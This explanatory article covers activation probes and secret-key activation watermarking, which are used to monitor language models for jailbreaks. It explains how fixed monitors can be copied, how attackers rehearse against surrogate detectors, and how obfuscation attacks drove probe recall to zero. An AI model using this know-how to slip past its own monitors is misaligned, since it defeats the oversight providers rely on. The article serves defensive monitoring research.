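# Secret-key randomisation of activation monitors for language models: how it resists adaptive evasion and where it fails

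## What an activation monitor does, and why a fixed one can be copied

Companies that run large language models train them to refuse dangerous requests, but some users still get harmful answers with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around that training. Providers therefore also run monitors, which check prompts or responses while the model is in use. An activation monitor checks the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while other monitors check the text. Secret-key randomisation protects an activation monitor from attackers who practise on a copy of it. The provider uses a secret random seed, the key, to choose its detector from a publicly known family, so an outsider who builds a detector by the same method gets a different one. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev et al., 2026) applied this idea to language models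 by fine-tuning a model so that its activations line up with a secret direction whenever a response breaks a policy.

### From activations to an alert

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an activation for the token, which is a vector of typically a few thousand numbers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) gives the example of Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, or about 188,000 numbers for every token. The model computes these numbers anyway to choose its next token and normally discards them afterwards, so a provider can read them with almost no extra computation. Nobody assigned meanings to the individual numbers, but training leaves regularities in them, and activations from harmful exchanges tend to lie far enough from those of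 harmless ones that a flat boundary separates most of the harmful from most of the harmless.

A probe is a small classifier that finds this boundary. Engineers collect exchanges that carry a label, harmful or harmless, run them through the model, record the activations and fit a classifier to them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, learns one weight for each number in the activation and a constant. For an activation h it computes

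s = σ(w · h + b)

where w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products, b is the constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A sum of 2 gives a score of 0.88, a sum of −2 a score of 0.12. Geometrically, the list of weights w is a direction in activation space, and the score rises as the activation reaches further along it.

One token's score is weak evidence about a response of several hundred tokens, so the monitor has to combine the scores. A plain average can hide an attack. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks inside very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. If the monitor takes only the highest score, one stray token can get a harmless exchange flagged. Cunningham and colleagues use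 a short moving average. Their probe trains on the mean of 16 consecutive tokens and, in deployment, updates a running average that gives recent tokens more weight.

They also had to train the probe on labels that cover whole exchanges. Two responses may open with the same harmless paragraph and only one may later turn harmful, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of one half throughout the shared opening. Their training procedure gives most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores and almost none to tokens the probe already scores as harmless. The probe can then give the opening a low score and still give a high one when the harmful part begins.

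The monitor raises an alert when the combined score exceeds a threshold. Aremu and colleagues scored harmless responses that they had kept out of training and set the threshold at the value that only 1% of them exceed. Kramár and colleagues instead looked for the threshold that minimised the total penalty for errors, with penalties of 50 for a false alarm on an ordinary prompt, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a legitimate security question that resembles an attack. The low penalty for missed attacks makes sense because attackers are rare, while wrongly flagging even 1% of a million harmless responses produces ten thousand false alerts.

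What happens after an alert depends on whether the provider wants prevention or detection. Prevention keeps the harmful response from the user, either by training the model to refuse or by using a filter to cut the response off. With detection, the provider learns that a harmful response has occurred, possibly after the user has read it, and can then review the case, act against the account or repair the safeguards. The same monitor can serve either purpose. Aremu and colleagues intend their monitor for detection, and it gives the user no sign that it is running, whereas the system of Cunningham and colleagues refuses the exchanges it flags.

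### Measuring the errors

Suppose a provider tests a monitor on five harmful and ten harmless responses. The harmful ones score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20. The harmless ones score 0.80, 0.50, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.60, the monitor flags three of the five harmful responses, a true-positive rate (TPR, also called recall) of 60%. It also flags one of the ten harmless ones, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 10%. The evasion rate is the share of harmful responses that the monitor fails to flag at a stated FPR. In this example, it is 40% at an FPR of 10%.

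If the provider finds an FPR of 10% too high and raises the threshold to 0.85, the FPR falls to zero but the evasion rate rises to 60%. Every monitor involves this trade-off. Anthropic describes choosing a wider "safety margin" for the safety classifiers of Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, than for those of earlier models. It accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless security work in return for more confidence that they stop attacks.

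Another measure, the AUROC, does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful response scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The example contains 5 × 10 = 50 such pairs, and the harmful response scores higher in 42 of them, so the AUROC is 0.84. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, a monitor can have a good AUROC and still miss most attacks at the strict thresholds that a busy service needs, as this one does at a threshold of 0.85.

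Evasion figures from different papers may also measure different things. Aremu and colleagues measure the share of harmful responses that escape the monitor. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) multiply the attack's success rate by 1 − TPR, which gives the chance that an attempt both produces harm and escapes. If half of all attempts succeed against the model and the monitor misses 40% of those, the first measure is 40% and the second is 20%.

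### Monitors in service in 2026

The older alternative to a probe is a guard model, a separate language model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Publicly downloadable examples include LlamaGuard-3-8B and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B. A guard model is easy to install because it works on text from any source, whereas a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. But a guard model has to process the text from the beginning. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an external classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion arithmetic operations per token, more than 20,000 times the roughly 377,000 needed by a probe on all layers of the much larger Gemma 3 27B.

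The two kinds of monitor also make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two text classifiers ranked the exchanges more similarly than the probe and a text classifier did. Combining the probe with a text classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone.

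Anthropic built its production system on that result. A linear probe scores every exchange using activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model generates a response. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the text of the exchange. The final decision is based on a weighted sum of the two scores. In a month-long trial on live traffic from December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Its computing overhead was 3.5% of that of the previous generation of text classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4.0.

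The 0.05% figure is the share of all queries flagged, rightly or wrongly, since nobody labelled all those queries by hand. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, it is still a ceiling on the false-positive rate. The improvement over earlier systems is harder to judge. Anthropic compares the figure with 0.38% for the first published version, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a flag rate of 0.073% on production traffic for the previous-generation system they tested themselves, which makes the gain much smaller. Their evidence for robustness is that human testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours.

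Google DeepMind's probes, described by Kramár and colleagues, detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They use activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while the model processes the user's prompt, before it answers. They cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. Google has deployed probes that draw on this work in its public Gemini services. The error rates that Kramár and colleagues report come from test datasets and vary widely with the material. The table compares the probe they selected for further study with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text classifier.

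| Test material | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|
| False positives: ordinary short coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False positives: very long coding prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False positives: legitimate security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False positives: legitimate security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Misses: short attack prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses: attacks inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
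| Misses: attacks spread over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses: known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses: automated red-teaming | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe does about as well as the text classifier on most of this material, with a tiny fraction of the compute. It does worst on the last row, where an automated procedure disguised the requests, missing twice as many as the text classifier. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was also using probes to flag cyber misuse of Claude in real time and was preparing to block traffic it identified as malicious.

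### Copying a fixed detector

Each of these detectors is a fixed function, so it always returns the same score for the same activations or text. This makes the monitor predictable and easy to calibrate in ordinary use, but it also lets anyone with a copy predict the original's output.

If a monitor catches 95% of the harmful responses that some kind of jailbreak produces, an attacker who tries such prompts on the live service will probably trigger an alert at the first success, which the provider can then investigate. With a private copy of the model and the monitor, the same attacker can generate candidates and discard those that the copy flags. About one harmful response in twenty will pass. The attacker then sends the corresponding prompt to the live service, where the monitor is the same function and will pass the same response. The model picks its words partly at random, so it may answer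 differently the second time, but the monitor adds no uncertainty of its own. The provider notices nothing, because the failed candidates never reached its servers and the successful one raised no alert. It has no incident to study and so no reason to repair the monitor.

An attacker can copy an openly available guard model by downloading it. To copy an activation monitor, the attacker needs both the monitored model's weights, which produce the activations, and the probe that scores them. The weights are public for many models that hosting companies serve, such as those of the Qwen and Kimi families. The probe may be private, but an attacker who trains a new one on public examples of harmful and harmless exchanges is likely to find much the same direction, because the direction that separates harmful from harmless activations is a property of the model. The new probe's numbers can differ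 from the original's, as long as it usually gives the same verdict.

This route is much harder for closed models such as Claude and Gemini, because outsiders cannot compute their activations. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that hidden weights already partly protect some providers, and they think a key is most useful where the base model is public or easy to approximate.

Anthropic argues that activations are harder to manipulate than text. Human testing of its system fits that claim, but the attackers were not given the monitor itself. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) showed that attacks could reduce the recall of harmfulness probes from 100% to 0%, although some probe designs resisted better than others. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result with detectors built by other groups. They gave the attacker full access to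 the model and the detector, and set each detector's threshold at a false positive rate of 5%. One detector, which compares activations with a fixed "refusal" direction, had its true positive rate fall to nearly zero, and 78% of attempts on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna both produced harmful output and escaped detection. The attacker's view of the detector therefore matters much more than whether the detector works on text or on activations.

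Error rates on fixed test sets are a poor measure of this danger. Anthropic's researchers made this point in 2025 when they reported on the forerunner of the present system. A classifier that reused the model's own computation and added only one layer's worth of work slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% to the computation, but the researchers advised against relying on such figures until someone had tested the classifier with adaptive attacks.

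Aremu and colleagues call an attack adaptive to a family of monitors if the attacker, while preparing it, submits material to some member of the family and uses the resulting score or verdict to create or select the attack. An attack is non-adaptive if its preparation does not depend on the output of any monitor in the family. The distinction does not depend on how persistent the attacker is. Someone who rewrites a prompt a hundred times in response to the model's refusals is still making a non-adaptive attack. An attack is adaptive if someone takes ten old jailbreaks from the internet and keeps the two that a home-made probe fails to flag.

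### What the key hides, and from whom

Aremu and colleagues propose a remedy based on a principle from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works, so long as the key stays secret. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a provider can publish its whole monitoring procedure, including how it generates keys, and keep only one random seed secret. An attacker can then build any number of similar detectors with other keys, but doesn't know which of them, if any, makes the same decisions as the deployed one. A conventional probe has no secret key. Its security depends on hiding the weights of the probe or the model, and anyone with the right data can approximate the probe.

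How much a secret helps depends on what else the attacker can reach, and researchers distinguish three levels of access to the deployed detector:

- No-box: the attacker may know the method but has no access to the deployed detector.
- Black-box: the attacker can submit inputs to the deployed detector and learn its scores or verdicts, without seeing how it arrives at them.
- White-box: the attacker sees the detector's internals, which for a keyed detector includes the key.

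These terms describe access to the detector, and an attacker may have a different level of access to the language model it monitors. For example, the attacker in the study by Aremu and colleagues has black-box access to the model, because he can query it as any customer can, but only no-box access to the monitor.

This attacker is strong in other respects. He knows the base model in full, the monitoring algorithm and the distribution from which the provider draws its keys. The deployed model is a fine-tuned version of the base model, and he can send it unlimited queries but sees only its answers. He also has unlimited computing power for his own simulations. He does not know the key, cannot query the detector, never learns whether it flagged a response, and does not see the random numbers that the service uses to pick words. The contest ends with the first harmful response, and he wins only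 if the detector fails to flag it. Since he gets no feedback from the detector, sending more queries does not improve his chance on any one of them.

Most of these assumptions favour the attacker. Providers do publish their methods, as Anthropic and Google did in January 2026, and hosting companies do build on public models. The exception is the assumption that the attacker cannot see the detector's verdicts, and Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query the detector. A provider can keep verdicts hidden by logging alerts and reviewing them later. But a monitor that cuts off responses, like the one on Claude Sonnet 4.5, reveals a verdict to the user each time it does so, and each one can help an attacker work out what the key was meant to hide.

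## Activation watermarking: marking violations with a secret direction

In activation watermarking (AWM), the provider seeds a random number generator with the key to produce a random vector, called the key direction, in the activation space of one or more layers. The provider then fine-tunes the model so that its activations turn towards the key direction in harmful responses and away from it in harmless ones. To check a response, the provider measures how closely its activations align with the key direction.

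The name comes from text watermarks, which help people recognise what a model has written. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes one that selects a random set of "green" tokens before each word and makes the model slightly more likely to use them. A statistical test can then find the surplus of green tokens in any copy of the text, without access to the model. An activation watermark exists only in the activations that the provider's machines compute while the model writes, not in the text, and it should appear only when the response breaks a policy.

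### Drawing the key direction

The random number generator produces a vector v with as many numbers as an activation in the chosen layer. It draws each number independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The same seed always gives the same vector, so the provider can rebuild the detector direction from one short secret. The normal distribution is a good choice because rotating the space leaves it unchanged, so all directions are equally likely. An attacker who knows the procedure therefore has no reason to guess one direction before another.

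AWM compares the activation h_t of token t with the key direction by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

c_t = (h_t · v) / (|h_t| |v|)

The numerator is the dot product, and |h_t| and |v| are the vectors' lengths. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If the provider uses several layers, it draws one vector for each and adds the cosines. Aremu and colleagues used a single layer in their experiments, so the formulas omit the layer.

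A cosine has the same range however long the activations are, unlike the simpler dot product, and activation lengths vary enormously. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of text watermarks made by adding a fixed vector to a model's activations, gives typical lengths of about 100 in one layer of Llama-3.2-1B and about 2,200 in one layer of Qwen3-1.7B. Using a cosine also prevents fine-tuning from raising the score of harmful responses just by making their activations longer, without turning them towards the key direction.

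Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal, although in two or three dimensions they often have a large cosine. If we rotate the space so that one of two random unit vectors lies along an axis, the cosine between them is the other vector's coordinate on that axis. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) reaches the same order of magnitude by treating the first vector as the "north pole" of a high-dimensional sphere, almost all of whose surface lies near the equator.

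Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a public model from Alibaba. *Reviser* (2026), a paper on text-editing models, lists Qwen2.5-7B with 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per activation. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the same dimensions for its predecessor. At this width, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√3584, or about 0.017, and more than 99% of random pairs form an angle between 87 and 93 degrees. A detector with a different key therefore measures an almost unrelated component of the activation. It may still miss some of the same responses, because a weakly marked response can go undetected under any key.

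### Why the model has to learn the direction

The same geometry makes the key direction useless as a detector in an untouched model. Harmful and harmless activations already differ there, but only along directions that the original training produced, and a random direction is nearly orthogonal to all of them.

An example with invented numbers shows how weak a probe along a random direction would be. Suppose that harmful and harmless activations lie three standard deviations apart along the best direction a probe could find, and that both groups spread out equally in every direction. A probe along the best direction would have an AUROC of about 0.98. Along a random direction, the gap shrinks in proportion to the cosine between the two directions, typically to 3 × 0.017, or about 0.05 standard deviations. The AUROC would then be about 0.51, compared with 0.50 for guessing. For half of all keys,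 harmless responses would score slightly higher than harmful ones.

Engineers normally fit a probe to the model, but with AWM they generate the detector's direction at random, keep it fixed, and fine-tune the model to match it. The key matters because the direction is arbitrary and only the fine-tuned model has learned to use it.

Adding the key direction to the activations by hand would mark harmless responses as well as harmful ones. The technique in *Perturbation, Not Provenance* adds its vector at every position while the model generates text, whatever the text is about. To mark only harmful responses this way, the provider would need to identify them in advance, which is what the monitor is for. Fine-tuning can instead tie the mark to what the model already computes about the content of its response.

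### Labels, onsets and the ramp

Aremu and colleagues trained on BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts and responses labelled harmful or harmless. Each training example has a prompt, a response, its label and an onset, which is the position in the response where the harmful content begins. To find the onsets, they ran Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model that classifies a response token by token, and took the first token it did not classify as safe. They set the onset to zero for harmless responses.

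The onset keeps the watermark off the opening of a harmful response. Harmful and harmless responses may both start with a friendly phrase and a sentence of general background. If training pulled the activations of these openings towards the key direction in harmful responses and away from it in harmless ones, the two pulls would partly cancel, and the detector might learn to react to stock phrases, which would cause more false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues had to solve the same problem when they trained their probes.

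After the onset, the strength of the watermark is set by a weight a_t, which rises linearly from 0 to 1 at the last token of the response. For example, in a harmful response of 100 tokens with an onset at token 40, the first 40 tokens are not used in training and token 70 has a weight of about one half. In a harmless response, the weight rises over the whole text. Aremu and colleagues chose a gradual increase because harmful responses tend to become more explicit as they go on. It also limits the effect of a misplaced onset, since the tokens next to the onset have the lowest weights.

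Aremu and colleagues describe the procedure as distilling a text-based monitor into the model's activations, and as with distillation, the watermark can only be as good as the labels that define it. If a type of harm is never labelled as harmful in the data, nothing in the training ties it to the key direction. Labelling the onset of harm too late wastes training signal, and labelling it too early puts the mark on harmless text. A GPT model and Qwen3Guard-Stream also supplied labels for the evaluation, so the researchers acknowledge that their results may share those models' blind spots.

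### The training objective

Fine-tuning has to change the activations without changing what the model writes. For this purpose, the provider keeps a frozen copy of the original model. Both models process the same training text, and for each token the procedure compares their probabilities for the next one. The measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL_t = Σ p₀(z) ln( p₀(z) / p(z) )

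The sum runs over every token z in the vocabulary, p₀(z) is the probability that the frozen model gives z, and p(z) is the probability under the model in training. The KL penalty is zero if the two models agree exactly, stays small for slight departures from the frozen model, and grows steeply for large ones. If there were only two possible next tokens and the frozen model gave each a probability of 50%, a shift to 60% and 40% would produce a KL of 0.02, and a shift to 90% and 10% would produce a KL of 0.51.

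The loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible, combines KL with the cosine:

Harmful response: loss = Σ ( KL_t − λ a_t c_t )

Harmless response: loss = Σ ( KL_t + λ a_t c_t )

Both sums run over the tokens from the onset to the end. The minus sign in the formula for harmful responses makes the loss fall as the activations turn towards the key direction, while for harmless responses the loss falls as they turn the other way. In their outline of the method, Aremu and colleagues say that training makes harmless activations orthogonal to the key direction, but under the formula the loss keeps falling as the cosine drops below zero. Training therefore pushes harmless activations towards the opposite of the key direction, and only the KL term limits this.

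The constant λ (lambda) sets the weight of the watermark term relative to the KL term. At λ = 5, raising the cosine of the last token by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.5, about as much as the shift from 50% to 90% would raise it. At λ = 1.5, the same rise lowers the loss by only 0.15. A higher λ therefore produces a clearer mark but lets the fine-tuned model drift further from the original. The two terms need not conflict much, because an activation contains thousands of numbers and some changes to them barely affect the next word.

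The KL term applies to both harmful and harmless responses. On a harmful training example, the model learns to mark its activations while predicting the same words as before. AWM does not train the model to refuse, which fits its purpose of detection.

### From token cosines to an alert

When the fine-tuned model answers a user, the provider records the activation of each response token at the chosen layer and computes its cosine with the key direction. The detection statistic T is a weighted average of these cosines:

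T = Σ u_t c_t / Σ u_t

The weights u_t play the same role as the ramp in training, but the sum covers the whole response because a newly generated response has no marked onset. For example, if a response has four tokens with cosines of 0.0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 and weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the products are 0, 0.05, 0.225 and 0.4. The products add up to 0.675 and the weights to 2.5, so the score is 0.675 / 2.5 = 0.27, compared with 0.20 for a plain average of the cosines.

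With a threshold of 0.25, the example response raises an alert under the weighted score but not under the plain average. The ramp helps here because the mark grows stronger towards the end. It lowers the score of responses whose harmful part comes early, so it helps overall only if harmful responses usually build up as Aremu and colleagues assume.

The provider sets the threshold τ on held-out harmless responses:

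flag the response if T > τ, where τ is the (1 − α) quantile of the harmless scores

Here α is the false-positive rate that the provider will accept, such as 1%. Every key needs its own threshold, because a new key requires another round of fine-tuning, and the resulting model will have a somewhat different distribution of scores. The guarantee also covers only traffic like the held-out responses. If users start asking a different mix of harmless questions, the actual false-positive rate can rise above α without any change to the detector.

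Aremu and colleagues say that AWM can work while the model is still writing. This is possible with a ramp whose weights grow in proportion to a token's position, as in the example, because the final response length affects every weight equally and cancels out of the weighted average. The provider can keep running totals of position times cosine and of position, and divide the first by the second after every token. An early alert would need its own threshold, because an average over ten tokens varies much more than an average over two hundred.

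Aremu and colleagues found that their detector sometimes missed harmful content that took up only a small part of an otherwise harmless response, or that appeared indirectly, as a story or a hypothetical case. Averaging causes the first problem, because a few well-marked tokens cannot lift the average above a strict threshold. If 20 tokens out of 200 have a cosine of 0.4 and the rest have a cosine of zero, the plain average is 0.04, which may be no higher than the average of many harmless responses. Indirect content is a separate problem because the mark itself may be weak.

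### Choosing the layer, the strength and the learning rate

The theory doesn't determine which layer to use or how strong the watermark should be, so Aremu and colleagues trained 72 versions of the 7B model and compared them. They tried three layers (6, 14 and 23), three learning rates (0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00003), four values of λ (1.5, 3, 5 and 7), and two ways of weighting the tokens (with the ramp or equally). The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model. The best overall combination was layer 23, the lowest learning rate and λ = 5.

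The four sets of jailbreaks used to test detection all derive from the same collection of harmful prompts, XSTest, and are named after the methods that produced them. Jailbroken disguises the text of a request, DeepInception wraps it in fiction, Multilingual translates it into nine other languages, and AutoDAN searches automatically for wording that makes the model comply. The ramp gave a higher AUROC than equal weights on all four sets.

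Layer 23 is about four fifths of the way through the model's 28 layers. Aremu and colleagues attribute its success to later layers representing more of a text's meaning. They argue that this makes it easier for training to attach the mark to harmful content there than in layer 6, which is closer to the individual words. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment compared only three layers and did not test the explanation separately.

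Higher learning rates moved the model further from the original, as measured by KL, and the versions that moved furthest did worst on tests of instruction following, mathematics and factual accuracy. Higher rates sometimes improved detection on Jailbroken and DeepInception, especially with the watermark in an early layer, but they worsened it on Multilingual, most of all at layer 6. A low learning rate was a compromise that worked well on all four sets and did the least harm to the model.

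The winning settings are best treated as provisional. The chosen layer and learning rate are at the edge of the range the researchers tried, so an even later layer or lower rate might do better. The researchers compared all 72 versions on the same four families of jailbreaks that they used for their main results, and picking the best one this way tends to make it look slightly better than it is. They also did not vary the key, so the comparison does not show how much luck with a particular random direction contributes.

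Training a model of this size takes little compute. It took one pass through the data and about four hours on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. The training texts were at most 512 tokens long, and test responses were typically limited to 128 to 256 tokens. Commercial models often write several thousand tokens per request, so a harmful passage can be a much smaller fraction of the response.

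The method also worked on Qwen2.5-14B, a model with twice as many parameters. The table gives the AUROC of the two watermarked models on each set of jailbreaks.

| Jailbreaks | Watermarked 7B model | Watermarked 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | 0.933 | 0.915 |
| DeepInception | 0.908 | 0.984 |
| Multilingual | 0.954 | 0.937 |
| AutoDAN | 0.887 | 0.891 |

The larger model did much better on DeepInception, where the share of pairs in the wrong order fell from about 9% to under 2%. It did slightly worse on Jailbroken and Multilingual and about equally well on AutoDAN. Two models are too few to establish a trend with size, but the result shows that AWM does not depend on some peculiarity of the 7B model. Aremu and colleagues say that AWM suits any language model, and nothing in the algorithm is specific to Qwen, but both models in these results are from the Qwen family. To use AWM, a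 provider must be able to fine-tune the model and read its activations. The provider would also have to search for good settings for each model, since the number of layers and the width of the activations vary.

### One direction for each policy

With a single key direction, an alert shows that a response broke some policy but not which one. A provider may want to treat leaks of personal data differently from instructions for making malware, and set a different threshold for each. AWM allows this by giving each policy its own random direction and training the model to turn its activations towards the direction of the policy it is breaking.

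Aremu and colleagues tested the idea with canaries, secrets planted in the model to see when it revealed them. They invented 20 people, whom they call entities, and gave each a name, a date and place of birth, a short biography and a password-like string of characters. They then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about these people until it could reproduce the facts. Each entity stood for one policy, which the model violated if it revealed that entity's data. The dataset had 3,000 examples for training, 100 of them set aside for evaluation, and 100 test prompts for each entity. Some test prompts were direct questions, and others framed the question as role play or a hypothetical.

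In this experiment, the researchers replaced the KL term in the loss with ordinary cross-entropy, which rewards the model for predicting the words of the training text. The model had to learn about 20 entities, and the KL term would have kept it close to an original model that had no information about them. The researchers also dropped the onset and the ramp and gave all response tokens equal weight. They identified examples that revealed personal data by using explicit labels or searching for phrases such as "date of birth". The results therefore support the idea of separate directions, but they do not test the exact procedure that produced the main detector.

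To check a response, the monitor computes the average cosine similarity between the response's activations and each of the 20 directions. If the highest average exceeds the threshold, the monitor raises an alert and identifies the entity assigned to that direction. For example, if the averages for three entities were 0.02, 0.31 and 0.05 and the threshold were 0.20, the monitor would identify the second entity. Harmless responses should stay below the threshold for every entity because training pushed their activations away from all the directions.

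The researchers assigned each test response to the entity with the highest average and were right about 80% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. No single entity attracted most of the errors, and no pair was confused in as many as 20% of cases. However, guessing is a weak comparison because the entities had distinctive names and the provider knew every secret string, so even a simple text search would find many of the leaks. AWM would be more valuable where the model paraphrases or encodes what it reveals, but the experiment did not measure how much it improves on a search in those cases.

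Aremu and colleagues trace the 20% of errors to responses in which the mark was weak. In those, a small chance alignment with another entity's direction can be enough to produce the wrong name. The space has ample room for 20 directions. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) works out how the angles among many random directions behave, including the most extreme ones. Twenty directions form 190 pairs, and at a width of 3,584 the largest absolute cosine among them is typically only about 0.05. With a thousand directions it would be about 0.08. Better training might reduce errors from weak marks, but drawing the directions more carefully would not help much.

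The researchers also tested each entity's direction as a separate detector, measuring how well it distinguished prompts about that entity from harmless prompts. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, much stricter than the 1% used for the main detector, these detectors caught an average of about 80% of the prompts about their entities. If that rate held in deployment, each detector would raise about 100 false alarms per million harmless requests.

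An estimate at such a low false-alarm rate is unreliable, though, unless the test includes very many harmless prompts. With 10,000 harmless prompts, a rate of 1 in 10,000 allows only one false alarm. The threshold then depends on the one or two highest scores among those prompts, and a different sample could shift it noticeably. Even for a threshold fixed in advance, one false alarm in 10,000 prompts is compatible with a true rate as high as 5 or 6 in 10,000. A looser target of 1 in 1,000 would allow ten false alarms in the same data and give a much steadier estimate.

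The figure also applies to only one detector. Suppose a provider runs 20 detectors and flags a request when any of them fires. If each detector falsely flags 1 in 10,000 harmless requests, the combined rate can reach 20 in 10,000 when the false alarms fall on different requests. To keep the combined rate at 1 in 10,000, the provider has to calibrate the threshold on the highest of the 20 scores, and this stricter threshold will miss more real leaks.

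The experiment seeded each direction with its entity's number, from 0 to 19. That is enough to test attribution, but an attacker who knew the method could regenerate all 20 directions. A service that used a separate direction for each policy would need to derive each one from a secret key and the policy's number. Real policies may also be harder to tell apart than invented people. A response that explains how to steal passwords with malware breaks rules on both fraud and hacking. Its activations may therefore line up with two directions, and a monitor that reports only the highest score would omit one of the violations.

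## Surrogate detectors: what an attacker can prepare without the key

An attacker without access to the deployed detector can build a surrogate detector and practise evading that instead. The surrogate is useful to the extent that it predicts the deployed detector's decisions, especially its misses.

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 prompts that each produce a harmful response, and the deployed detector would miss 300 of those responses. If he sends one of the prompts at random, he has a 30% chance of evading detection. He can instead rehearse by testing the prompts on a surrogate detector, then send one whose response the surrogate misses. Suppose the surrogate also misses 300 responses. If it is an exact copy of the deployed detector, he always evades detection. If the two detectors' misses are statistically independent, his chance stays at 30%, so rehearsal doesn't help. If the detectors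 have 150 misses in common, his chance rises to 50%. An evasion rate measured after rehearsal should therefore be compared with the rate for the same attacks without rehearsal, rather than with zero.

Researchers first studied this kind of transfer in image classifiers. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compared the gradients of pairs of handwritten-digit classifiers. A model's gradient describes the changes to an image that would alter its output most. When two models' gradients aligned more closely, the altered images that fooled them were more alike. But a symmetric measure of similarity can explain only part of transfer, because the success rate can change when the surrogate and the target swap roles, as it did in later work cited in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021).

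### Public guard models and retrained probes

A downloaded guard model is the best possible surrogate, since it gives the same results as the provider's copy on any text unless the provider has changed the model or its settings. If a probe's weights are private, the attacker has to train a substitute, which takes little data. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained a probe for each of 55 kinds of harm on ten harmful prompts per kind and ten harmless ones, and found high accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B. The test examples came from the same small collection, so accuracy on unfamiliar material could be lower. A surrogate also needs to make the same mistakes as the original, which is harder than being accurate.

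Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, measured how much a probe's direction changes after retraining on resampled data. The probes detected different kinds of moral content, such as harm or unfairness, in small open language models with 2,048-dimensional activations. Each probe learned from 32 pairs of sentences, one with moral content and one neutral. Reblitz-Richardson then retrained it 200 times, each time on 32 pairs drawn at random from the original 32, with repeats allowed. The average cosine between the new directions and the original one was above 0.80 in the middle and late layers and between 0.74 and 0.80 in the early ones. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so retraining produced much the same direction each time.

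An attacker with entirely different examples would probably do worse, because each of these random draws contained about 63% of the original pairs. But 32 pairs is a very small training set, and more data makes the result more stable. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) trained classifiers for visual concepts such as "striped" on the activations of image models and measured how much they varied between runs. In one layer, the variance was approximately 2.91/N + 0.0168, where N is the number of random examples in each run. By that formula, going from 10 examples to 1,000 cuts the variance from 0.31 to 0.02. If probes for harmful text behave similarly, a well-resourced attacker and a well-resourced provider will end up with similar probes, provided they use similar data.

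To copy a probe, an attacker needs to know or guess both what kind of material the provider trained it on and how the provider reads the activations. When Reblitz-Richardson compared probes for six kinds of moral content, the average cosine was between 0.22 and 0.27. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) computed a direction for each of several sources of malicious prompts in Google's Gemma model, by subtracting the average activation of harmless prompts from that of malicious ones. The directions for different sources had an average cosine of 0.18, which rose to 0.90 when an instruction to classify the text followed each prompt. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a provider should assume that the attacker knows both the kind of training material and the way the activations are read.

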